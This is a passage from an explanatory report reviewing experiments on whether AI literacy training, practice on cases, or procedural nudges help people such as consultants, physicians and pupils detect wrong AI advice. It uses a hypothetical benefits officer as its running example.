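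At the end, participants completed SNAIL. Those who rated their technical understanding higher tended to overestimate their scores on the problems by more, though the correlation was weak (0.21). The published figures imply that someone whose technical rating was one standard deviation above average would overestimate their score by about 0.8 of a question more than the average person. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about this small difference. People with higher technical ratings also did no better on the problems (correlation −0.06).

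The second experiment had 452 participants, of whom 245 used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone. To encourage honest reflection, the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates. The results for AI users were much the same. Technical understanding correlated with overestimation at 0.20 and with performance at −0.04.

However, the group without AI was almost equally overconfident, and both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four questions. Those without AI scored 9.7 and estimated 13.6, while the AI users scored 13.3 and estimated 17.1. AI raised scores on these problems, but people seem to be equally bad at estimating their scores with or without it.

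A single estimate of the total score is also a rough measure of judgement, because someone can misjudge her total and still know which of her answers are likely to be wrong. Participants therefore also rated their confidence after each problem. From these ratings, the researchers calculated how often a participant would be more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and the figure for AI users was 62% in both experiments.

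This measure is closer to what the benefits officer needs, because she has to know which of the system's recommendations to doubt. In the first experiment, it had no clear relationship with AI literacy. In the second, people who rated their technical understanding higher did worse on it, with a correlation of −0.21. A negative result in one of two experiments is weak evidence, but there was no sign in either that technical understanding helped.

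The study's main finding, that people with higher AI literacy assessed themselves less accurately, applies mainly to technical understanding. The correlation between overestimation and critical appraisal was 0.10 in the first experiment, too small to distinguish from chance, and 0.14 in the second. The correlation between overestimation and practical application was not distinguishable from chance in either experiment.

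Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggested in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy might be very technical and might not help people work well with AI. This explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is possible. People who generally think well of themselves will rate both their AI knowledge and their test scores highly, so the two ratings will rise together whatever they know. Fernandes and colleagues list self-reported literacy among the study's limitations.

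Participants rated their AI literacy after finishing the problems, so believing they had just solved 18 out of 20 with ChatGPT may have led some to rate themselves as more AI-literate.

### A little knowledge and a lot

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They tested this on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

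Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly or wholly obscured images, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

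One study measured people's AI background with an index that combined quiz scores, self-reported familiarity, and experience of AI and programming. The quiz counted for only a fifth of the index. People with the lowest scores on the index switched their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top.

| Measure of AI background | Switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
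|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Quiz answers | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The self-reports and the quiz showed a similar pattern. The rise was larger for familiarity, which people can gain from the news or friends without learning how AI works. This fits the idea that a little exposure makes people more willing to follow AI, and is a reason to be careful with very short courses.

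The right-hand end of the curve is much less certain than it looks. For the quiz, it depends on the 25 people who got everything right. For the combined index, the preprint's coefficients give 16% only at a score of 1.0. The highest score anyone had was 0.86, where the coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as at the left-hand end of the curve. The average score was only 0.23, so the survey provides far more evidence about people who know little than about experts.

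The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, above the scores of at least three quarters of respondents. Most people were therefore on the rising part, where somewhat more background went with somewhat more switching. (In the raw averages, before the researchers adjusted for age, education and other differences, the peak came earlier, close to the average respondent.)

Switching is also a poor measure of judgement, because a person may switch to either the right answer or the wrong one. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice from a system that might be more accurate. A person who never switched would be too stubborn to rely on the advice appropriately. Horowitz and Kahn's results show who follows AI advice, but not whether well-informed participants were better at recognising which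 advice was worth following.

The researchers also described some of the algorithms as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The description raised switching by less than two percentage points. A manager would hope that evidence of testing mattered far more, but participants had only seven seconds and an unclear picture of an aeroplane, so they had little chance to consider it.

### Programmers and bad code

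Leffrang, Passlack and two colleagues at the universities of Paderborn and Bamberg ran an experiment that separated good advice from bad. The study is one of the journal BISE's *Registered Reports*, so reviewers approved its methods before the researchers collected any data, which makes it harder to choose a hypothesis after seeing the results.

The protocol *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* called for at least 550 Americans who said they could program. They completed an AI literacy scale, then three short Python programming tasks. For each task, they wrote their own code, saw a solution from the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, revised their code if they wished, and learned how well both versions had performed. In the second task, one group received bad advice and the other good advice.

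The bad advice was a realistic mistake. In one example, the programmer has to remove incomplete rows from a table of job advertisements. Copilot has no access to the table, so it generates likely column names, including three that do not exist. The code looks professional but fails when run. A programmer can catch the error by comparing the code with the table on the screen, much as the benefits officer can catch a bad recommendation by reading the file.

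The researchers measured how far participants moved from their own answer towards the AI's. This measure, called the weight of advice, is simplest with numbers. If someone estimates 100, the AI advises 200 and they settle on 125, they have moved a quarter of the way, so the weight of advice is 0.25. For code, the researchers planned to compare how similar the versions were.

Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, found that AI-literate people took less advice, especially when it was bad but also when it was good. The researchers therefore describe both beneficial and detrimental mistrust.

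Whether such a pattern helps depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a less literate officer accepts 95% of right advice and rejects 40% of wrong advice, like the trusting officer in the earlier example, while a more literate colleague accepts 90% of right advice and rejects 50% of wrong advice. Assume again that rejecting advice always reverses the outcome.

| Out of 1,000 files | Less literate officer | More literate officer |
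|---|---|---|
| System wrong on 100 | 895 right | 860 right |
| System wrong on 500 | 675 right | 700 right |

The more AI-literate officer does better than a less literate one with a system that is wrong half the time, but worse with a system that is wrong a tenth of the time, even though she behaves the same way with both. Experiments on bad advice have to include plenty of it, so they will tend to make mistrust look more useful than it would be in an office with an accurate system.

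This is still the most encouraging of these results for AI literacy, because it shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. But the participants were programmers, and people who understand AI well may simply be better at programming. The protocol included adjustments for coding performance and experience to try to account for this. For a benefits officer, the equivalent of programming skill would be knowledge of refuges and payment rules.

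### Clinicians and antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for patients with major depression, based on short written cases. Some cases came with a machine-learning recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation, and others came with neither. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if it matched the consensus of experts in psychiatric drugs. Seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy.

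The clinicians also reported how familiar they were with AI. According to the protocol of *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, which cites the study, those unfamiliar with AI were seven times more likely to choose treatments in line with the recommendations than those who knew it well. The figure is probably an odds ratio, because a ratio of probabilities would mean that clinicians who knew AI well followed at most one recommendation in seven. With an odds ratio of seven, if clinicians who knew AI well agreed with the system 40% of the time, those unfamiliar with it would have agreed about 82% of the time.

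The gap is large on either reading, and the clinicians were doing something close to their real job. The figure shows that familiar clinicians relied less on the system, but that helps patients only if the clinicians' own choices are better than the system's.

### Why the results differ

Differences in method explain much of the apparent disagreement among the four studies. Greater knowledge of AI was associated with more overconfidence in one study, with first more and then less switching in another, and with less reliance in the other two.

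| Study | Participants | Measure of AI knowledge | Outcome | People with more knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | American adults | Self-rating, after the task | Estimated score minus actual score | Overestimated slightly more and scored no better |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Adults in nine countries | Quiz, familiarity and experience | Switching after AI advice | Switched more, then less |
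| Leffrang and colleagues | Americans who could program | Literacy scale, before the task | Advice taken, good and bad | Took less, especially bad advice |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Clinicians | Self-reported familiarity | Agreement with recommendations | Agreed less often |

First, the two studies sampled different people. Programming experience raised a person's score on Horowitz and Kahn's index, so a group of programmers would score well above the general public. If reliance falls as knowledge rises in that range, a study of programmers should find that the more literate ones take less advice, which is what Leffrang and colleagues found. The two results may describe different parts of one curve, but this is a guess because the data on the highest scorers are weak.

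The tasks also differed greatly in how easily participants could catch an error. Programmers could check code against a table they had been given, and they received feedback after every task. People looking at a hidden aircraft had almost nothing to check. Participants who could not solve a logic problem themselves had only ChatGPT's argument to rely on, and knowing how a language model works is not enough to identify which step of an argument is wrong.

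The outcomes these studies measured matter most for assessing governance judgement, because a person can be overconfident about her total score and still reject bad advice, or follow less advice and be wrong more often. Only Leffrang and colleagues compared how knowledge related to good and to bad advice, and they found a mixture of discernment and general wariness. The other three studies show at most that people who know more about AI follow its advice less, not that they judge it better.

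### Why a correlation cannot credit the training

Participants in all four studies came with whatever knowledge they already had. Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned the advice each person saw, so differences in results between kinds of advice were caused by the advice. They could not randomly assign who had learned to program or read about AI. People who had done so differ from others in many ways, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured.

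An agency that evaluates an optional course has the same problem. Suppose 100 officers take the course and 100 do not. Conscientious officers are more likely to sign up, so they make up 80% of those who take it and 40% of those who don't. Suppose also that conscientious officers catch 60% of the system's errors, other officers catch 20%, and the course has no effect.

The officers who took the course will catch 52% of errors on average (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20), and the others will catch 36% (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20). The manager sees a gap of 16 percentage points and books the course again for next year. If she tested everyone's knowledge of AI, she would probably find that the officers who knew more also caught more errors, because conscientious people read more.

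The bias can also make a course look less effective than it is. If managers send their weakest officers, the course could help every one of them and still leave them behind colleagues who didn't take it. Measuring officers' skills beforehand would reveal some of this, but those who volunteer may be the ones who would have improved anyway. To separate the effect of the course from the effect of who takes it, managers would have to choose at random who goes first.

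## Experiments that trained people before they judged AI advice

In a few experiments, researchers have trained some people and not others before showing them AI advice. One took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Some consultants had half an hour of training in GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available, before using it on a problem that it got wrong. They did worse than colleagues who used GPT-4 without the training, although the difference could be due to chance.

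### Half an hour of training for consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, describes an experiment with 758 BCG consultants. They had good reason to try hard, because taking part could affect their annual bonuses and BCG told supervisors which consultants did best.

The researchers gave 373 of the consultants a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The chief executive of a fictitious clothing company wants to know which of its three brands to invest in. Each consultant had a spreadsheet of financial results, notes from interviews with company insiders and up to an hour to write a recommendation. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, as the letter does in the refuge file. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when it had the interviews as well.

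The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and the training. They divided the other 385 the same way but gave them 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as thinking up a new shoe and writing a press release for it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business case: chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Business case: average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
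| Business case: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Tasks that suited GPT-4: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Taken together, the consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand 19 percentage points less often than those without it, and this harm is statistically clear. They were free to reject GPT-4's answer, and most of the consultants without AI solved the case.

The harm from the training is less certain. About 84 of the 119 consultants with GPT-4 alone were right, compared with 75 of the 125 who also had training. If the training had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance 8% to 10% of the time, depending on what the researchers adjusted for, which is above the usual 5% threshold. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the training's effect from a fall of 22 percentage points to a rise of one. BCG would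 have needed a little over 300 consultants in each group to have a good chance of confirming a gap of this size.

These results are very hard to reconcile with the idea that half an hour of training makes staff much better at catching this error. However, they don't prove that training makes staff worse at it.

#### What the consultants learned

The journal article calls the training a prompt engineering overview, but BCG's own report, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), describes something broader. Trainees first heard about good ways to use GPT-4 and saw them applied to a sample task. They then practised by using GPT-4 on a warm-up case they had just solved without it. Those about to do the business case also learned about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve problems. They saw an example of it failing at reasoning, and the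 trainers cautioned them against relying on it heavily.

The consultants received prompting tips and a warning about over-reliance in the same half hour of training, so the result counts as much against the warning as against technical skilling. It suggests that telling people a system can fail may not help them much when it does.

Candelon and colleagues raise the possibility that the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. This would fit Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people with a little AI background switched to an AI's advice more often than people with none.

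The other results in the table point to a related explanation. The training may have made consultants more willing to accept GPT-4's output without making them better at telling good output from bad. On the tasks that suited GPT-4, accepting its work was usually wise. Candelon and colleagues found that for every 10% by which a consultant's final text departed from GPT-4's draft, its quality ranking fell by about 17 percentile points. Greater acceptance would therefore raise quality on those tasks and lower accuracy on the business case, which is what happened. It would also help explain why the trained group finished the business case almost five minutes sooner than the group with GPT-4 alone. The statistical evidence for that time difference is much stronger than for the difference in accuracy.

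Another possible explanation is that better prompts drew more convincing wrong arguments out of GPT-4. Many consultants said afterwards that they found its reasoning very convincing. The trained group also wasn't faster on every task. On the tasks that suited GPT-4, it was slightly slower than the group that had GPT-4 but no training, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

The training gave a small extra benefit on those tasks, about 0.2 points out of 10 on top of the 1.3 points that GPT-4 added by itself. When footwear design specialists regraded the same work, the extra benefit fell just short of statistical significance in most analyses.

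#### Persuasive mistakes

The third row of the table should worry a manager who reviews her officers' written reasons. Graders who had not been told the right answer scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. The consultants with GPT-4 got higher scores, even when they had chosen the wrong brand. After adjustments for other differences, their arguments for the wrong brand scored between 1.4 and 1.8 points higher than those written without AI.

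Suppose an officer uses a chatbot to write her note explaining why she held the refuge resident's payment. The note could be clear and well organised but wrong, and a manager who read only the note would probably approve it. To catch the error, the manager would have to open the file and find the letter herself.

Skill at the job only partly protected the consultants. They had all solved a similar case without AI first, and GPT-4 reduced performance on the business case by 17% even among those who had done best on that earlier case.

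#### One case and an old model

The business case had one right answer, and the researchers chose the case because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. A consultant who distrusted GPT-4 completely would have lost nothing. The experiment could therefore detect training that made people too trusting but not training that made them too wary, which is the danger for an officer with a fairly accurate fraud score.

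The result also comes from only one case. Another case might have given a different result if the training was a poor match for this one, for example because the failure in the demonstration looked nothing like the failure in the test. The participants were volunteers, mostly early in their careers, and their firm judged them on the quality of their work rather than their speed. A benefits officer with a daily quota has even less reason to spend time on a convincing answer.

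The April 2023 version of GPT-4 is now old. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* notes that a new model may be able to do a task that earlier ones could not, so a current model might well choose the right brand. But the question of how people behave when a system is wrong remains.

### Physicians with twenty hours of training

Half an hour of training is very short, so it is reasonable to ask what happens after a proper course. All the participants in a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 were physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

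*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a trial in which 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could see ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), these were meant to be errors that a trained doctor could identify.

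Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those given error-free advice.

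These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the second group's advice was correct. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group scored about 62% on the other three. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

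The trial cannot show whether the 20 hours of training had any effect, because every physician received it and the researchers varied only the advice. If untrained physicians would have scored 60% with the same flawed advice, the training prevented much of the damage. If they would have scored 73%, it made no difference, and if they would have scored 80%, it did harm. Finding out would require a comparison group of similar physicians who have not yet taken the course.

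What the trial does establish is that errors in AI advice can still mislead physicians after far more training than most national programmes offer.

Over-reliance also doesn't explain the whole 14-point gap. A physician who spots a planted error and ignores the advice still has to make the diagnosis alone, while a physician in the other group has correct advice on the same patient. The first physician might score lower because she had less help. The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, which probably explains much of it, but they would have needed a third group without advice to separate the effect of following bad advice from the effect of missing good advice.

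Two other medical experiments leave the same question open, because they required every participant to have trained in AI and so did not test the effect of training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial with 60 licensed physicians. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a change to the procedure with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

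*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a diagnosis with a chatbot. They did not reliably distinguish the chatbot's helpful influence from its harmful influence. However, second-year students know little medicine, and it is hard to recognise a wrong diagnosis of a disease one has barely studied.

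### A four-minute lesson

Several of the experiments with an untrained comparison group took place in schools. Unlike benefits officers, pupils have no professional knowledge to draw on, and nobody loses a month's income when they are wrong. Their results can still show whether a lesson changes how people treat AI advice.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a written lesson on 36 final-year high school pupils in Estonia. The lesson explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, described its limitations with screenshots of its mistakes, and gave tips on prompts and sensible use. Pupils spent about four minutes on it. A randomly chosen comparison group read only a short general introduction to ChatGPT.

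All the pupils then saw eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four answers were right and four were wrong but looked trustworthy at first. For each puzzle, the pupil decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer or solve the puzzle without it.

| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |

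The fall in the first row is too small to distinguish from chance, but the rise in the second row is statistically significant. The pupils who read the lesson became more suspicious of ChatGPT's answers in general. They rejected wrong answers about 14 percentage points more often than right ones, compared with 25 points in the comparison group. If anything, the lesson made them slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

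If an agency's officers responded to a lesson in the same way, they would reject wrong advice about 7 percentage points more often and right advice about 18 points more often. Assuming that rejecting a recommendation always reversed the outcome, the lesson would improve their decisions only if the system were wrong on more than 71% of files, and no agency should use a system that inaccurate.

With only 36 pupils, these numbers are very uncertain. By a rough calculation, the lesson's true effect on how often pupils accepted wrong answers could be anywhere from a 27-point fall, which would be a great success, to a 13-point rise. The experiment therefore found no clear reduction in over-reliance, but it did not rule one out.

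Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds reading the lesson, about a fifth of those who received it. This left fairly diligent readers, which should have favoured the lesson. An agency can't exclude officers who click straight through a training module, because they will still be deciding files.

#### Rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one

The puzzles also show that scepticism alone is of limited use, because most of the pupils who correctly distrusted ChatGPT could not solve the puzzle themselves. Across both groups, pupils rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times but then chose the right answer only 22 times (about 32%). Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time.

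In the 1,000-file example, rejecting bad advice always produced a good decision, because there were only two outcomes. Many real decisions have more than two possible outcomes. A doctor who rejects an AI system's diagnosis still has to find the correct one, and a recruiter who distrusts a ranking still has to rank the applicants. A benefits officer is in a better position than the pupils only because she knows the payment rules and can understand the letter.

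Pupils who took longer to make their first decision tended to accept fewer wrong answers, but they also tended to reject more right ones. These are correlations, so it is unclear whether the extra time caused either. They suggest that telling people to slow down could make them more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The pupils thought fairly well of the lesson. They felt better informed than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so an evaluator relying only on that questionnaire would have reported that the lesson succeeded.

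#### Lessons that did reduce over-reliance

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts had better results. In Chiang and Yin's 2021 experiment, a short text warned people that an AI system performed worse on data unlike the data it had learned from, and this reduced over-reliance. In Morrill and Noetel's 2023 experiment, university students read a text for about five minutes and then showed less over-reliance and less under-reliance.

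The difference may be due to how specific the message was. A pupil told that "ChatGPT makes mistakes" has no way to choose among eight answers, whereas one told that "this system does badly on unfamiliar data" knows which answers to doubt. An agency could apply this idea in two sentences, by telling officers that the fraud model never receives letters and that it often gives high scores to people who have recently moved. This would direct their attention to the files where they are most likely to find a mistake. But the explanation is only a guess from a few small differences between experiments, and Morrill and Noetel's text was about AI literacy in general, according to Puppart and Aru.

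### A two-hour workshop

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tried a longer, more active form of teaching with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. In a two-hour workshop, pupils learned how chatbots generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and changed the prompt if necessary.

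Two days later, the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts without telling anyone. The final sample was 116 pupils, of whom 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not.

The pupils who had attended used the vague prompts 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. When they used one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, about twice as often as the others. They were also better at judging whether its answers were correct. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, compared with 10.3 for the others.

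This is the most encouraging result for teaching from the school experiments, but the task is less like a benefits officer's job than it first appears. The pupils were judging suggested questions to put to a chatbot, whereas the officer judges advice about a decision. Refusing a vague prompt shows that a pupil noticed missing information, which is a useful habit, but the pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot was correct are closer to the officer's work.

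The workshop may also have made pupils more willing to reject prompts of any kind. They rejected 26% of the good prompts, compared with 21% in the comparison group, though this difference could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues used signal detection theory to measure how well each pupil distinguished good prompts from vague ones. The workshop group did better on average, but this difference could also be due to chance.

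However, rejecting a good prompt did less damage after the workshop. In the comparison group, pupils scored about four points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted it. Pupils from the workshop scored no lower when they replaced one. They seem to have learned to keep the information that made the original prompt good. This would be valuable in an officer too, because overriding a score for a bad reason does less harm if she then checks the claim properly.

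The school timetable, rather than randomisation, determined which classes went to the workshop, so the two groups may have differed in science ability or in how well their teachers had taught them. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but were absent for the test at the end of the school year. If these were the less committed pupils, their absence would make the workshop look more effective. Pupils also had to remember the material for only two days, and Clerc and colleagues describe the results as short-term effects.

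The pupils also answered questions about their attitudes to AI, how much they trusted it and how well they thought they monitored their own thinking. None of their answers reliably predicted how they behaved with the chatbot or how well they did.

### A tutorial on one's own mistakes

People may also misuse advice because they misjudge themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied this with 249 participants who answered logical reasoning questions with the help of an AI system. Participants who overestimated their own performance tended to reject too much of the system's advice, presumably because they saw little reason to take it.

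Some participants received a tutorial that showed them the AI's advice could be wrong and helped them see how well they were doing. The tutorial made self-assessments more accurate and reliance on the AI more appropriate among people who had overestimated themselves, but it may have made reliance less appropriate among those who had underestimated themselves. Explanations that broke the AI's reasoning into logical steps did not help either group.

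This is a reason for managers not to send everyone on the same course. One officer might override a third of recommendations because she trusts her instincts, while another almost never overrides because she assumes the system is more accurate. A reminder that the system makes mistakes might persuade the second officer to challenge it, but could make the first even more likely to reject its recommendations. Each would learn more from seeing how many of her own past overrides had been correct.

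The puzzles and the reasoning questions had right answers, and participants could learn them immediately. Benefits work often has neither right answers nor immediate feedback. If the officer pays a claimant and nobody investigates later, she may never learn whether the claim was honest, so the agency would have to build her tutorial from old files with known outcomes.

### Practice on realistic cases

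Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Training Towards Critical Use* that there may be no right answer of the kind these experiments assume. They study child maltreatment screening, in which a worker reads a report about a family and decides whether someone should investigate. An AI system gives the worker a prediction, but it predicts something different from what the worker has to decide, so scoring the worker's decisions against the system's target would measure the wrong thing.

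The benefits office has a version of this problem. A fraud score might predict whether an officer will decline a payment, while the officer's job is to decide whether the claimant is entitled to one. The prediction and the correct decision usually match, but they would differ in a run of refuge cases.

Kawakami and colleagues propose a different goal, critical use, in which a person weighs a prediction against information she has and the system lacks. They tested whether practice could teach this in a randomised online experiment. Novices worked through realistic screening cases with AI predictions, much faster than real work would allow and without consequences for mistakes.

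As the novices practiced, their pattern of disagreement with the AI came to resemble that of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they used the case narrative, which the AI model had no access to, to decide when to rely on the model's predictions. The benefits officer has to do something very similar with the letter from the refuge.

Learning to disagree with the AI where experienced workers do is also closer to governance judgement than anything the other experiments taught, and it required no lesson in how the model worked. But experienced workers can be wrong. They can share a prejudice, for example against families who move often, and novices who learned to match them would learn the prejudice too. An agency that trained its officers this way would need to choose its practice cases carefully and have someone outside the team review the model answers.

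In the exercise, the participants also had time to read each narrative and were more or less told to do so. The experiment does not show that they would still have read to the end if thirty more families had been waiting.

### Why some training may work better

The pupils in the French workshop and the novices in the screening experiment practised judging AI output, whereas the Estonian pupils only read about it. This suggests that practice is the important part. But the consultants in the BCG experiment also practised, so practice alone may not be enough. As BCG describes it, they practised using GPT-4 to solve a case. Practising how to catch its errors would be a different exercise, in which people check files that the trainer knows contain errors and are told afterwards what they missed.

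Trainers could also decide what to teach by testing staff on a mix of good and bad recommendations to see which mistakes they make. If officers mostly accept bad recommendations, a warning might help. If they already reject many good ones, the same warning would probably make matters worse, as it seems to have done with the Estonian pupils.

None of these experiments compared technical training with the same amount of practice on cases, though many employers have to choose between the two. An agency with 60 officers could run the comparison itself. It could randomly assign 20 to a two-hour course on how the fraud model works and 20 to two hours of practice on old files with feedback, while the last 20 waited until the following month for training. Before then, all 60 would decide the same set of files, some with planted errors, during an ordinary working day. With so few officers, each would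 have to decide many files for the agency to detect a small or moderate difference. Several agencies could also pool their results.

Of the experiments in the table, only BCG's compared trained and untrained professionals. In the rows for pupils, the figure for the trained group comes first.

| Study | Design | Participants | Training | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* | Random assignment to training | 244 consultants with GPT-4 on the business case, and 129 without AI | About 0.5 hours | Wrong brand chosen by 40% with training and 29% without; p = 0.08 to 0.10 | Not measured on this case |
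| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Random assignment to good or flawed advice; everyone trained | 44 physicians | 20 hours | Scores 14 points lower with flawed advice; effect of training unknown | Effect of training unknown |
| Puppart and Aru | Random assignment to training | 36 high-school pupils | About 4 minutes | Accepted 49% and 56% of wrong answers; not significant | Rejected 37% and 19% of right answers; significant |
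| Clerc and colleagues | Assignment by class | 116 middle-school pupils | 2 hours | Used 52% and 67% of vague prompts; significant | Rejected 26% and 21% of good prompts; not significant |
| He and colleagues | Random assignment to training | 249 online participants | One tutorial | Reliance better in people who overestimated themselves, possibly worse in those who underestimated themselves | Part of the same measure |
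| Kawakami and colleagues | Random assignment, online | Novices | One practice session | No score against right answers; disagreement with the AI came to resemble that of experienced workers | No score against right answers |

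## Experiments that changed the procedure instead of the training

Instead of training its officers, an agency can change the conditions in which they decide, such as when they see a score, what appears beside it, how long they have, and what they must answer for afterwards. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier studies of medical diagnosis in which checks at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a pause, improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did. The results with AI advice are more mixed.

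### A traffic light for physicians

Qazi and colleagues tested a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. In their experiment, 72 physicians each diagnosed six patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. To take part, physicians needed at least ten hours of earlier training in using ChatGPT or a similar model, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating output.

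A randomly chosen group saw the nudge whenever they opened a recommendation. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation had its own accuracy rating and a coloured light. Qazi and colleagues produced these by prompting three AI models from different companies for confidence scores on the recommendation and averaging the scores.

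The light was red if the three models' average confidence rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident. For example, if ChatGPT were usually right 90% of the time, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would show the physician a red light because they average 85%.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The change to the screen helped physicians who had already taken a course, although the benefit could range from very small to large.

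This overall figure combines the nudge's effect when ChatGPT was right with its effect when ChatGPT was wrong. If the score weights the six cases equally and the nudge made no difference when ChatGPT was right, it must have raised scores by about 15 points when ChatGPT was wrong. If it also led physicians to reject some good advice, lowering their scores on those cases by 5 points, it would have raised scores on the other cases by about 20 points. A hospital would want to know which of these happened, because its own system should be right far more than half the time.

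The errors in the experiment may also have been easier to detect than those in a hospital. The researchers had altered the advice on purpose, and AI models can probably spot a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. Suppose a benefits agency asked three models to check its fraud score but gave none of them the letter from the refuge. All three might agree with the score, and the officer would see a green light on a file where she most needed to stop.

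### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing interrupts people's quick, habitual judgement so that they have to think about the case. One form makes them commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested this form and two others, a 30-second wait and a button people had to click to see the advice.

The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system gave suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately, while others got them with one of the forms of cognitive forcing.

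| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. People given cognitive forcing followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who had only the explanation.

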